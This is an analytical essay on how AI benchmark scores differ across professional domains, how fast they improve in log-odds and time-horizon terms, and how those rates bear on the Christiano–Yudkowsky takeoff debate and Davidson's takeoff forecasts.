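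Law is the clearest example of how much scores depend on the test. On Agents' Last Exam, models from the first half of 2026 earned about half the available credit in business and law. On GDPx, newer models scored almost nothing in law. The difference must come from the tasks, the grading or both, because AI did not get worse at legal work in between. In a third test, Harvey LAB-AA, models search several documents for the relevant facts and produce a piece of legal work. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2, so at least one model can pass some demanding legal assignments.

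Results can also differ between neighbouring fields. GDPx has separate domains for finance and quantitative trading. Nearly every model failed every task in finance, but Opus 5.5 led in quantitative trading. A broader test would have combined the two into a single finance score.

Domains are hard to match across tests. APEX-Agents covers only banking, consulting and law, while OccuBench, another test of professional work, covers 65 specialised domains. AI's weakest domain on one test may be missing from another, and a broad label such as "finance" can refer to quite different tasks. A claim that AI is further from expert level in law than in engineering doesn't deserve much weight unless it holds on several tests, and few such claims currently do.

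### Distance from experts or strict grading?

A score on its own doesn't show how far AI is from an expert. In Epoch's test with the card-based video game Slay the Spire, Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest. Either score alone could mislead readers about how well the model plays. It is more useful to compare the model with the best human players, who win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest difficulty.

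The professional tests mostly lack a human score of this kind. GDPx's leaderboard lists 20 models and no people, and the main results of Agents' Last Exam include only AI systems. An expert completed each original project in Agents' Last Exam, but that work is the reference for grading, so it would pass almost automatically.

A second expert might not meet every requirement of these tasks. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and a competent professional meets each one 95% of the time. That professional would complete only about 60% of such tasks in full. An AI score of 23.6% on the Full-Spectrum tier is much closer to expert level if experts would score 60% than if they would score 95%. Researchers could find out what experts would score by giving a few dozen of the tasks to other professionals, but this would be expensive because the original projects took days or weeks.

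Epoch comes closest to a human comparison, since its employees do this kind of work regularly and a designer made the same chart as the models. But a score of 100% represents what Epoch wants from employees, and Hong and colleagues do not give an average score for actual employees in their summary. A new hire might also miss some of the items on a first attempt without feedback.

Partial credit helps to show how much of the problem is strict grading, because agents that failed mainly through one small mistake per task would still have high partial scores. On the Near-Term tier of Agents' Last Exam, Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 38.1% of the tasks and had an average score of 64.7%, so it earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. Some of those were probably near misses. On the hardest tier, no combination of agent and model in the table averaged more than 12.8%. Gates may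 have turned some decent attempts into zeros, but strict grading seems unlikely to explain most of the missing credit.

The two best models on Epoch's test also averaged 65%, yet none of their work was acceptable. Their failures were spread across the tasks, whereas Codex completed some tasks perfectly and did badly on others. An employer who knew in advance which tasks Codex would complete perfectly could hand those over entirely, but would need a person to check and correct everything the two models produced.

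The low scores on GDPx are the hardest to interpret. Kan and colleagues write about the difficulty of making tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time, which suggests they wanted tasks at about that level. If so, a best score of 12% mostly confirms that they succeeded. The same companies could have written easier legal tasks and reported 50% with the same models. GDPx should still be useful for measuring later models' progress on these tasks, provided the suppliers' customers don't train on them.

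## Whether domains improve at the same rate

METR's comparison suggested that AI is at very different levels in different fields but improves at similar rates, since most time horizons doubled every two to six months. Differences within that range still compound quickly. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours, or two working days, if it doubled every six months, and to 4,096 hours, or about two working years, if it doubled every two months.

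Smaller differences also compound. METR's doubling times were about three months for contest mathematics and four for software. Over two years, the first gives 256-fold growth and the second 64-fold, a fourfold difference. It's unclear from the data whether a one-month difference is real, since METR's estimate of the software doubling time once fell by about 20% just because METR changed the set of tasks.

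### Yearly gains on one scale

Doubling times also say little about how much more often AI succeeds at a given task. That depends on the success-duration slope as well:

yearly gain in log-odds = slope per doubling × doublings per year

For METR's software tasks, each doubling of AI's time horizon raises the log-odds of success by 0.6. A four-month doubling time gives three doublings a year, so the log-odds rise by 1.8. A task on which AI succeeds half the time would have a success rate of 86% a year later.

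The MIT survey's doubling time of 2.7 months gives 4.4 doublings a year, but its slope for frontier models is only 0.093 per doubling. The log-odds of success therefore rise by 0.41 a year, which would turn a 50% success rate into 60%. The raw success rates roughly agree, as the rise that Mertens and colleagues report on 1.5-hour tasks works out at 0.35 a year or more. The horizon doubles faster in the survey than in METR's tests, but the log-odds of success rise less than a quarter as fast.

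Success rose faster in driving than in the MIT survey, even though the doubling time was seven times as long. Tesla's horizon doubled only every 20 months. METR's method for driving amounts to assuming a constant risk of failure, so the slope of 0.6 doesn't apply, but the gain can be calculated directly. A drive with a 50% chance of finishing without a disengagement would have a 63% chance a year later, a gain of 0.55 in log-odds.

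Where a test reports success rates at two dates, the gain is the difference in log-odds divided by the time between them. On the Remote Labor Index, 2.5% is −3.66 in log-odds and 41.3% is −0.35. That is a rise of 3.3 in about twelve and a half months, or 3.2 a year. The table applies these methods to the main results:

| Measure | Change | Period | Yearly gain in log-odds | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
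| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% to 97.6% | July 2025 to September 2026 | 5.7 | 99.7% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% | October 2025 to November 2026 | 3.2 | 96% |
| GDPval, wins and ties | 39% to about 80% | Summer 2025 to June 2026 | 2.2 | 90% |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% to 35% | March to October 2026 | 2.2 | 90% |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% to 46% | March to October 2026 | 1.8 | 86% |
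| METR's software tasks | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Since 2024 | 1.8 | 86% |
| Tesla driving | Horizon doubles every 20 months | Up to mid-2025 | 0.55 | 63% |
| MIT survey, frontier models | About 60% to above 70% | Spring 2024 to summer 2025 | 0.41 | 60% |

The close match between OpenAI's research tasks and METR's software tasks is encouraging, because OpenAI's figures are calculated directly from success rates and need no assumption about the slope. The two highest figures are less certain. If GPT-6 Astra had solved one fewer FrontierMath problem, the gain would be 5.1 instead of 5.7.

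On the Remote Labor Index, the July score of 15.8% and the score of 41.3% both imply a yearly gain of roughly 3, but both came after the agents received better tools and larger budgets. Before that change, the best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 4.17%, for Claude Opus 4.6. If that result dates from soon after the model's release in February 2026, the gain until then was about 1.6 a year. This estimate rests on four extra projects, so it could easily be off by a factor of two, but it suggests that a good part of the later yearly gain of 3.2 came from the new setup.

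### Differences between tests and differences between domains

The gains in the table differ by a factor of 14, but many of the rows also differ in who graded the work, which tasks were used and what tools the AI had. The choice of test could change the apparent rate by a factor of four, even in roughly the same domain. METR's software tasks show a gain of 1.8 a year. Nearly all job families in the MIT survey improved by similar amounts, and if computer and mathematical work was one of them, its gain was about 0.4.

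Unreliable grading may explain part of this. If raters in the MIT survey gave the wrong verdict 15% of the time, in either direction, an observed rise from 60% to 70% would correspond to a true rise from 64% to 79%, and the yearly gain would be 0.57 instead of 0.35. That error rate is plausible because two such raters would agree about 75% of the time, slightly more often than GDPval's experts did. But correcting for it would close only a small part of the gap with METR.

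A test's mix of tasks also affects how fast AI appears to improve. If AI always passes a third of the tasks, always fails another third, and improves from 20% to 80% on the rest, its overall score rises from 40% to 60%. That is a gain of 0.8 in log-odds, compared with 2.8 on the tasks that changed. A survey that samples ordinary office work will contain many tasks that are already easy for AI, whereas FrontierMath Tier 4 contains problems chosen to be near the limit of what AI might soon do. Tests of the second kind will show faster progress even if the underlying ability improves at the same pace.

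The survey also covers models only up to August 2025, while the Remote Labor Index starts in October. If AI progress sped up between the two periods, the index would show faster improvement for that reason alone.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures, using data from 2023 onward. It fitted eight kinds of curve and checked which best predicted later results. For three of the measures (METR's time horizons, Epoch's general index and a combined index of mathematics tests), the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast.

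The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is also a programming test, but models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. If the difference is real, AI can improve at different rates on two kinds of programming, and a single rate for software could be misleading.

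Log-odds are a convenient common scale, but they aren't the true units of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to every measure of AI progress. In its example, someone's chance of beating you in a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. Those steps are equal in log-odds, but they needn't be equal gains in mathematical ability.

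Comparisons of improvement rates are therefore worth checking on more than one scale. Scores on the Remote Labor Index improved nine times as fast as those in the MIT survey in log-odds, about eight times as fast if quality follows a bell curve, and nearly five times as fast in percentage points. The index shows faster improvement on all three scales, but the size of the difference varies.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

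Instead of converting scores by hand, Epoch AI estimates a common scale from the scores themselves. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number, based on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method resembles the one exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an equation that amounts to:

log-odds of the expected score = benchmark's slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty)

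This is the same curve as for time horizons, with difficulty in place of task length. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that have taken different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

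The current version of the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The index adjusts scores so that guessing earns zero and a perfect model would get full marks even if some questions are faulty. Because the index includes GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, OSWorld 2.0 and METR's time horizons, it can't serve as an independent check on them.

The slopes explain how the same general improvement can look fast on one test and slow on another. Epoch AI compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The two have the same estimated difficulty, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The log-odds increase by 0.8 on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI.

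METR's tasks fall in between. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the time when the index came out is that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, ten points would add 1.2 to the log-odds. Rows of the earlier table could therefore differ by a factor of two or three even if a single ability drove all the scores.

The index makes it hard to distinguish a steep benchmark from a domain in which AI is improving quickly. If AI were improving twice as fast at mathematics as at everything else, mathematics scores would climb steeply as the general index rose. The calculation would then attribute the faster progress to steep slopes on the mathematics benchmarks.

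Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software can't show whether the two domains improve at the same rate, because Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only each model's capability, using the benchmarks in one domain. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* states that this makes all the domain indices rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The indices can still show a sudden jump in one domain, or that a company's models have become relatively better at mathematics.

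Equal scores in different domains also do not mean that AI is equally close to experts in each. Epoch AI points out that the index measures how hard tasks are for language models, not for people. A model with the same index in mathematics and software might be far better than most mathematicians but worse than most programmers.

### What scores have in common and what is left over

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is why a single score can be a useful summary of their ability. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on a test in a different category almost as well as it predicts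 its rank on another test in the same category.

Principal-component analysis is another way to measure this overlap. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, called the first component, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. If a single ability determined all the scores, the first component would account for nearly all the variation.

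Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, found that the first principal component explained about half of the variance in benchmark scores. The benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive and fairly similar weights, so it appears to reflect general ability. The second component was borderline when compared with random data, and the rest were no larger than those in random data.

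Models that scored high on that second component were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, hence the title. Computer use and research mathematics, which earlier sections compared, are therefore at opposite ends of the main pattern that general ability doesn't explain.

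Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on models that had similar results on other benchmarks. This probably makes the scores look somewhat more consistent than they are. Results could still differ considerably across benchmarks, since half the variation lay outside the first component.

In a newer analysis, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a much higher figure, with the first component explaining 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. These benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, and all required short answers or short programs. Epoch's collection also included computer use, vision and a factory-building game, so its tests unsurprisingly had less in common. Krakauer also cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which a general factor explained about 66% of the variation.

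Researchers have disagreed even about how many separate abilities AI models have. One analysis found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the difference to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling test collections that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has an equivalent for AI.

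Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. He takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. He may be right, but the later figure comes from just four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still explain around 60% of the variation on average, so 64% is no evidence of a strong general factor and only weak evidence of anything else, including specialisation. Krakauer also says the data are insufficient to confirm a second factor.

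*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single index with four. It models each benchmark as drawing on a mixture of four skills, named after the tests that depend on them most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did.

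The divisions don't follow occupations. The Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, both depend mostly on skill at long practical tasks, although one involves floor plans and jewellery and the other code. Science questions and research mathematics share a different skill. This suggests that the form of the work, such as answering a question or completing a project, affects AI performance more than the profession it comes from. It would also help explain why law or education can rank high on one test and low on another.

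The analysis of four skills doesn't settle whether domains improve at the same rate. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs of the calculation gave different answers until the researchers added two assumptions. The first was that people with more expertise are at least as good at every skill as people with less. The second was that a new model will probably improve on its predecessor, and by more if more time has passed. Where scores are missing, part of the reported progress therefore comes from the second assumption. The researchers see no slowdown on the skills they could track and a possible acceleration on long practical tasks, which fits the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores.

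### Why similar rankings do not mean equal progress

Correlations between benchmarks seem to support equal rates, but they measure something else. Suppose a company releases one model a year for three years:

| Model | Software tasks | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 50% | 12% |
| Third | 90% | 14% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation is also 1, because each test rises in equal steps. Krakauer's analysis first rescales every benchmark to have the same spread, which makes the two columns of scores identical, so a single component explains all the variation. Yet the log-odds rise by 2.2 a year in software and by 0.2 in law. At that pace, the legal score would take about nine more years to reach 50%.

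High correlations are also nearly guaranteed when the models span many years. METR's time-horizon results cover models from 2019 to late 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Recent models differ less from each other, so when a comparison includes only those, chance and small differences in training affect the ranking more and can lower the correlations. This could explain part of the weakening that Krakauer found.

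Low correlations don't prove unequal progress either. If Anthropic's models led in software and OpenAI's led in mathematics, models released in the same month might rank in opposite orders on the two subjects, even if the best scores in both rose at the same rate.

Whether progress in one domain will carry over to others depends on why scores rise together. Epoch's late-2025 analysis describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single ability underlies performance on all tasks, so improving it improves results everywhere. In the "contingent" one, each skill needs its own work, and scores rise together only because companies pay for training in everything at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

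The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, where equal rates of improvement would result from how companies spread their spending, and a field that nobody paid for could fall behind. Anthropic concentrated on practical coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, because it would be wasteful if general training were enough. But the question remains open, since specialised training could still produce gains that carry over widely.

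### The work that benchmarks leave out

All these comparisons depend on which kinds of work have tests. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents to the occupations in O*NET. By far the largest share of the examples belonged to computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Several other fields also involve mostly digital work but have very few tests:

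| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the categories in the researchers' map of work domains. GDPval, with only 220 tasks, tied with one other benchmark for the widest coverage, at 47.8%. SWE-bench, whose scores appear in almost every announcement of a new model, covered 13%. The benchmarks included little personal care or other low-paid service work.

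Benchmarking effort was similarly concentrated on a few skills. Most of it went into finding information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of employment when skills are weighted by their importance in each job. The benchmarks largely omitted dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. A benchmark of a manager's work might therefore include filling in a budget but not arguing over whose budget to cut.

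These shares are approximate. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to do the matching, and it agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time. They also took only a sample from most large benchmarks, so the percentages depend more on which 43 benchmarks they chose than on how many tasks exist. They included only benchmarks in which an agent acts in an environment, which leaves out law exams and medical questions. A different selection would change the figures, but programming would probably still dominate.

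Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mostly to convenience. Tests are easiest to build, and models easiest to train, where a program can check the result. Epoch AI found its clearest evidence of acceleration in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

This kind of selection can make rates look more alike than they are. Suppose the yearly gain in log-odds ranges from 0.2 to 4 across all kinds of work, but researchers build lasting tests only where it exceeds 1.5. The measured rates would then differ by less than a factor of three, even though the actual rates differ by a factor of 20, because the slow domains would be missing from the comparison.

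Newer tests based on paid work reduce the problem but don't remove it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents and expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness. But they describe the tasks as well defined and relatively self-contained, so even near-perfect scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions. These tests cover more fields than programming benchmarks, but within each field they still favour the work that is easiest to hand over and grade.

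The best way to find out whether progress spreads to other domains on its own would be to test models on something developers haven't trained them for. Epoch's late-2025 analysis proposes this but notes that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. WeirdML comes fairly close to such a test, and its scores have kept rising, but without the acceleration seen elsewhere.

The MIT survey is still the main source on how fast AI is improving at management, the largest of the gaps by pay. It found similar gains there, which is evidence that progress extends beyond code and mathematics. But because the survey used short written answers, it can't measure how fast AI is improving at deciding what to do when information is incomplete or colleagues disagree.

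## How far apart domains would reach expert level

If AI's time horizon grows at about the same rate in most domains, as METR's comparison suggested, the time between two domains reaching expert level can be calculated from the gap between their horizons.

### From a gap in horizons to a gap in dates

Suppose the horizon in one domain is R times shorter than in another, and both double in a time D. The domain that is behind then trails by:

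lag = D × log₂(R)

Here log₂(R) is the number of doublings between the two horizons.

In March 2025, METR estimated that AI's time horizon for computer use was about 50 times shorter than for the leading group of domains. That gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months if each doubling takes four months, which is consistent with METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. Earlier software results give a rough check that doesn't depend on this calculation. METR's best estimate of the software horizon for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, is 3.5 minutes, and two years later the computer-use horizon was only 1 to 2.5 minutes.

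The table shows the lag in months for other doubling times, and for the lowest and highest of METR's estimates of the gap:

| Doubling time | 40-fold gap | 50-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 months | 16 | 17 | 20 |
| 4 months | 21 | 23 | 27 |
| 5 months | 27 | 28 | 33 |
| 6 months | 32 | 34 | 40 |
| 7 months | 37 | 40 | 47 |

The lag depends much more on the doubling time than on the exact size of the gap. Errors of a factor of two are common in the human task times, but an error of that size in METR's estimate of the gap would change the lag by only one doubling time.

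The rough figures for 2026 give a longer lag. With horizons of 40 hours for software and 21 minutes for computer use, the gap is 6.8 doublings. At one doubling every five months, computer use would reach 40 hours about 34 months after August 2026, in mid-2029. The computer-use horizon could plausibly be 5 to 45 minutes, which would make the lag 45 months at the low end and 29 at the high end.

### When one domain improves more slowly

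Small differences in AI's current level delay expert performance only slightly, but differences in its rate of improvement can delay it by years. A horizon that doubles every four months goes through three doublings a year, while one that doubles every 20 months, as that of Tesla's driving software did, goes through 0.6. The gap between them grows by 2.4 doublings, or about fivefold, each year.

The lag formula still works if D is the slower domain's doubling time and R is the gap on the day the faster domain reaches expert level. Suppose two domains start with a one-hour horizon and expert level is 32 hours in both, but one horizon doubles every four months and the other every 20. The faster domain needs five doublings, so it reaches expert level after 20 months. By then the slower one has doubled once and is still short by a factor of 16, so it needs another 80 months, or almost seven years.

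With doubling times of four and five months, the same two domains would reach expert level only five months apart. Differences of that size are hard to detect with current tests, but they also matter less.

A lagging domain could also improve faster than the leader. If its horizon doubled every three months and the leader's every four, it would gain one doubling a year on the leader. Closing a 50-fold gap would still take more than five years.

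### Expert level may need a different horizon in each field

So far, we have assumed that expert level requires the same time horizon in both domains. If the required horizons differ, the lag changes by one doubling time for every factor of two between them.

Differences in task length can even reverse the order in which domains reach expert level. Suppose an engineer's job requires a 40-hour horizon, while an office job consists of half-hour tasks. The office job needs a horizon 80 times shorter, or 6.3 fewer doublings, which more than makes up for AI's horizon being 50 times shorter in office work than in software. If both horizons double every four months, AI would reach expert level in the office job nearly three months before it did in software. A field whose typical project takes 1,000 hours would need another 4.6 doublings beyond 40 hours, or about a year and a half.

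Fields that require higher reliability would also reach expert level later. With METR's usual slope of 0.6 per doubling, the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. Compared with a field that needs 50% success, one that needs 80% would therefore reach expert level about nine months later, and one that needs 99% two and a half years later. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. If they grow more slowly, as the 80% horizon apparently did on OpenAI's internal research tasks, fields where mistakes are dangerous would fall further behind.

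The required horizon also depends on familiarity with the project. In METR's comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems, so AI could need a horizon 5 to 18 times longer to match an insider. At four months per doubling, that adds 9 to 17 months. If every field needed the same extra factor, all the dates would be later, but the gaps between fields would stay the same. The gaps would widen only if insider knowledge mattered more in the fields where AI is already behind.

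### The same calculation with success rates

Where tests report success rates instead of horizons, the lag is:

lag = gap in log-odds ÷ yearly gain in log-odds

In the MIT survey, AI succeeded on 49.8% of legal tasks and 69.0% of tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, a gap of 0.81 in log-odds. If the log-odds rise by 0.35 a year in both domains, AI would reach 69.0%, or any higher success rate, about 2.3 years later in law than in repair work. At 0.41 a year, the gain that Mertens and colleagues estimate for frontier models, the lag would be two years.

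Legal and repair work are at opposite ends of the survey's 22 job families, so if all 22 improved at the same speed, they would reach a given success rate within about two years of each other. METR's results also put the gap for computer use at about two years, because the difference in performance is larger than in the survey but growth is faster.

The survey's figure is only an illustration. The success rates pool old and new models, so the gap for the best models could be different. People from each occupation rated the answers for their own field, and lawyers may simply be stricter than mechanics. The screening had also excluded the actual repair work. If every rating were independent, sampling error alone would put the gap between 0.6 and 1.0 and the lag between 1.7 and 2.9 years. Each person rated several answers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

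The biggest assumption is that AI improves equally fast at repair and legal work. At 0.35 a year, it would reach a 90% success rate in repair work after four years and in legal work after 6.3. If it improved half as fast at legal work, it would need 12.6 years to reach that rate, and the lag between the two fields would grow from 2.3 years to 8.6. The survey has too few legal ratings to rule this out.

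Log-odds also show how much progress in two domains would overlap. With METR's software slope, a 50-fold gap in time horizons between software and computer use equals a gap of 3.4 in log-odds on tasks of the same length. When AI completes 90% of software tasks of a certain length, it would complete about 23% of equally long computer-use tasks, so progress in computer use would be visible before progress in software was finished.

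### Does a spread of years mean a gradual arrival?

The dispute over whether advanced AI will arrive abruptly or gradually is usually framed as one about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. The two sides disagree about more than how far apart domains will reach expert level, but a staggered arrival seems to favour the gradual view. If AI mastered software two years before office work, office workers would have two years' warning.

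AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for slow takeoff, which Christiano (2018) defines as the world economy doubling over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it doubles over any one-year period. He reasons that worse versions of something are easier to build, so weaker systems should come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across all domains. He also argues that a somewhat weaker AGI would have almost as large an impact. He thinks history mostly supports this argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

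Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the fast view, replied to Christiano in an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), where Christiano applied his argument to single domains. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each domain, pass slowly through the range of human performance on many tasks, and then take roughly a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact.

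The share of GDPval comparisons that OpenAI's models won or tied rose from 12.5% to about 80% in roughly two years. The best score on the hardest FrontierMath problems rose from 5% to nearly 98% in 14 months. Both gains were fast, but neither was a jump from useless to superhuman within weeks. In software, the time horizons METR measures grew through many intermediate models, much as Christiano expected when he predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants".

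Yudkowsky argues that a modest change in the design of a mind can "eat whole swaths of domains at once", because gradual progress in technology need not produce gradual effects. A nuclear reactor just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction produces almost nothing, and a tiny improvement takes it past that point. His main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution selected human brains for things like making handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could later design nuclear plants.

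On Yudkowsky's view, the fact that domains have advanced at different times so far shows only that AI hasn't yet reached a general core. In 2021 he said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big business ten years later without being AGI. He imagined useful products in areas where AI can learn from huge datasets or by playing against itself. That describes AI's strength in mathematics and code fairly well, so today's uneven levels fit his view as well as Christiano's.

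The steady progress within domains still favours Christiano somewhat, because he predicted it and Yudkowsky made no firm prediction. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if OpenAI's Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Since his view allowed almost any path, smooth progress is little evidence against it, but also little evidence for it. Christiano still thought there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

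Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that AI companies are trying to make their products useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. The companies should therefore make the easy improvements early, which makes sudden leaps less likely. But he also expects faster improvement where people have spent little money, and he explains the jump in computer Go partly by a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers. A neglected profession could see a similar jump if companies started spending heavily on it. If its horizon then doubled every two months while the leading domain's doubled every four, it would close a 50-fold gap in about 23 months.

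Evidence for Yudkowsky's general core would be a single new model that brought AI close to expert level in many unrelated fields where it had been years behind. The closest candidate so far is Claude Fable 5.2, which more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index. But without results by category, nobody outside the project can tell how broad that improvement was, and changes in the test conditions may explain part of it. Computer use doesn't show this pattern, since it still lags behind software.

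A two-year spread also fits badly with Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which the economy completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. There wouldn't be time for the four-year doubling between the first domain reaching expert level and the last. It would have to start while AI was still below expert level, or slow adoption would have to delay the one-year doubling. Both are possible, but a two-year spread doesn't imply either. Tests of ability also can't show whether a slightly weaker AGI would have nearly the same impact, which is the premise Yudkowsky attacks most directly.

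### Two years is short for institutions

Gradual progress can still be too fast for the people who have to respond to it. Tom Davidson's 2023 forecasting model helps show this because it measures takeoff by the spacing between tasks. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines takeoff as the period from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2022. Progress in the model is continuous, with no sudden breakthrough.

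Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Davidson's forecast as three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them. The article compares this change to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. However, Davidson measures tasks rather than jobs, and many jobs mix easy tasks with hard ones.

Davidson gives these probabilities, on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100:

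| Takeoff lasts less than | Whole economy | AI research and development only | Whole economy, if AGI is easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | Not given | Not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The last column assumes that training AGI would take about 100,000 times less computing power than Davidson's central estimate. He says that his probabilities are not robust.

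His model applies the logic of the lag formula to training compute instead of task length. He guesses that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) as AI able to do 20% of them. He expects effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Going from 20% of tasks to all of them would take 5.7 years at the fivefold rate and two years at the hundredfold rate.

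The main reason for a long takeoff in the model is comparative advantage: AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others. Davidson points out that comparisons between chimpanzees and humans leave this out because they treat intelligence as a single scale. The measured 50-fold gap in horizons between software and computer use supports him, since we would expect such a gap if AI's abilities were very uneven. But nobody has shown how a gap in horizons converts into a gap in training compute, so METR's two-year figure can't confirm Davidson's three-year figure.

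Davidson also expects AI to speed up its own development, which in his simulations shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. If AI progress accelerated by that much in every domain, METR's 23-month lag would shrink to about nine months. Estimates based on today's doubling times may therefore overstate how far apart domains will reach expert level.

Adoption will probably take longer than any of this. Davidson expects about ten years between AI doing 20% of economic tasks in practice and doing more than 95%, if developers manage to make AGI follow human intentions. New technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth. Workers and organisations will also resist being replaced, and people will be cautious about handing over decisions. Yudkowsky gives even more weight to such obstacles. In his example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes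 years.

If companies adopt AI slowly, workers would notice less of a difference between two fields where AI reaches expert level two years apart. Suppose companies in each field adopt AI steadily over ten years, and the second field starts two years after the first. When adoption is complete in the first field, it would be 80% complete in the second. For most of the decade, workers in both fields would experience roughly the same change at the same time.

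Workers would then gain little protection by moving to a domain where AI is further behind. A US law degree normally takes three years, so a programmer who retrained as a lawyer because AI was two years behind in law would graduate after it had caught up. Mertens and colleagues, whose survey found broad improvement, similarly warn that workers may not find safety by moving to other text-based tasks that AI currently does less well. They think governments still have several years to prepare.

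Fast progress could also skip the stage in which people and AI share a job. Davidson argues that giving AI a fifth of someone's tasks usually requires reorganising the rest, because the tasks depend on each other. Companies might not have time to do this if full automation were only a few years behind. Ability tests can help estimate the gap between partial and full automation, but they don't measure how quickly a hospital or a tax office can reorganise.

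### The slowest skills set the date

Both interpretations assume that the measured domains represent work as a whole. As METR warned, the date of automation will probably depend on the last skills AI acquires, which its comparison may not have included. The gap between software and computer use could therefore be much smaller than the gap between software and the hardest parts of ordinary jobs.

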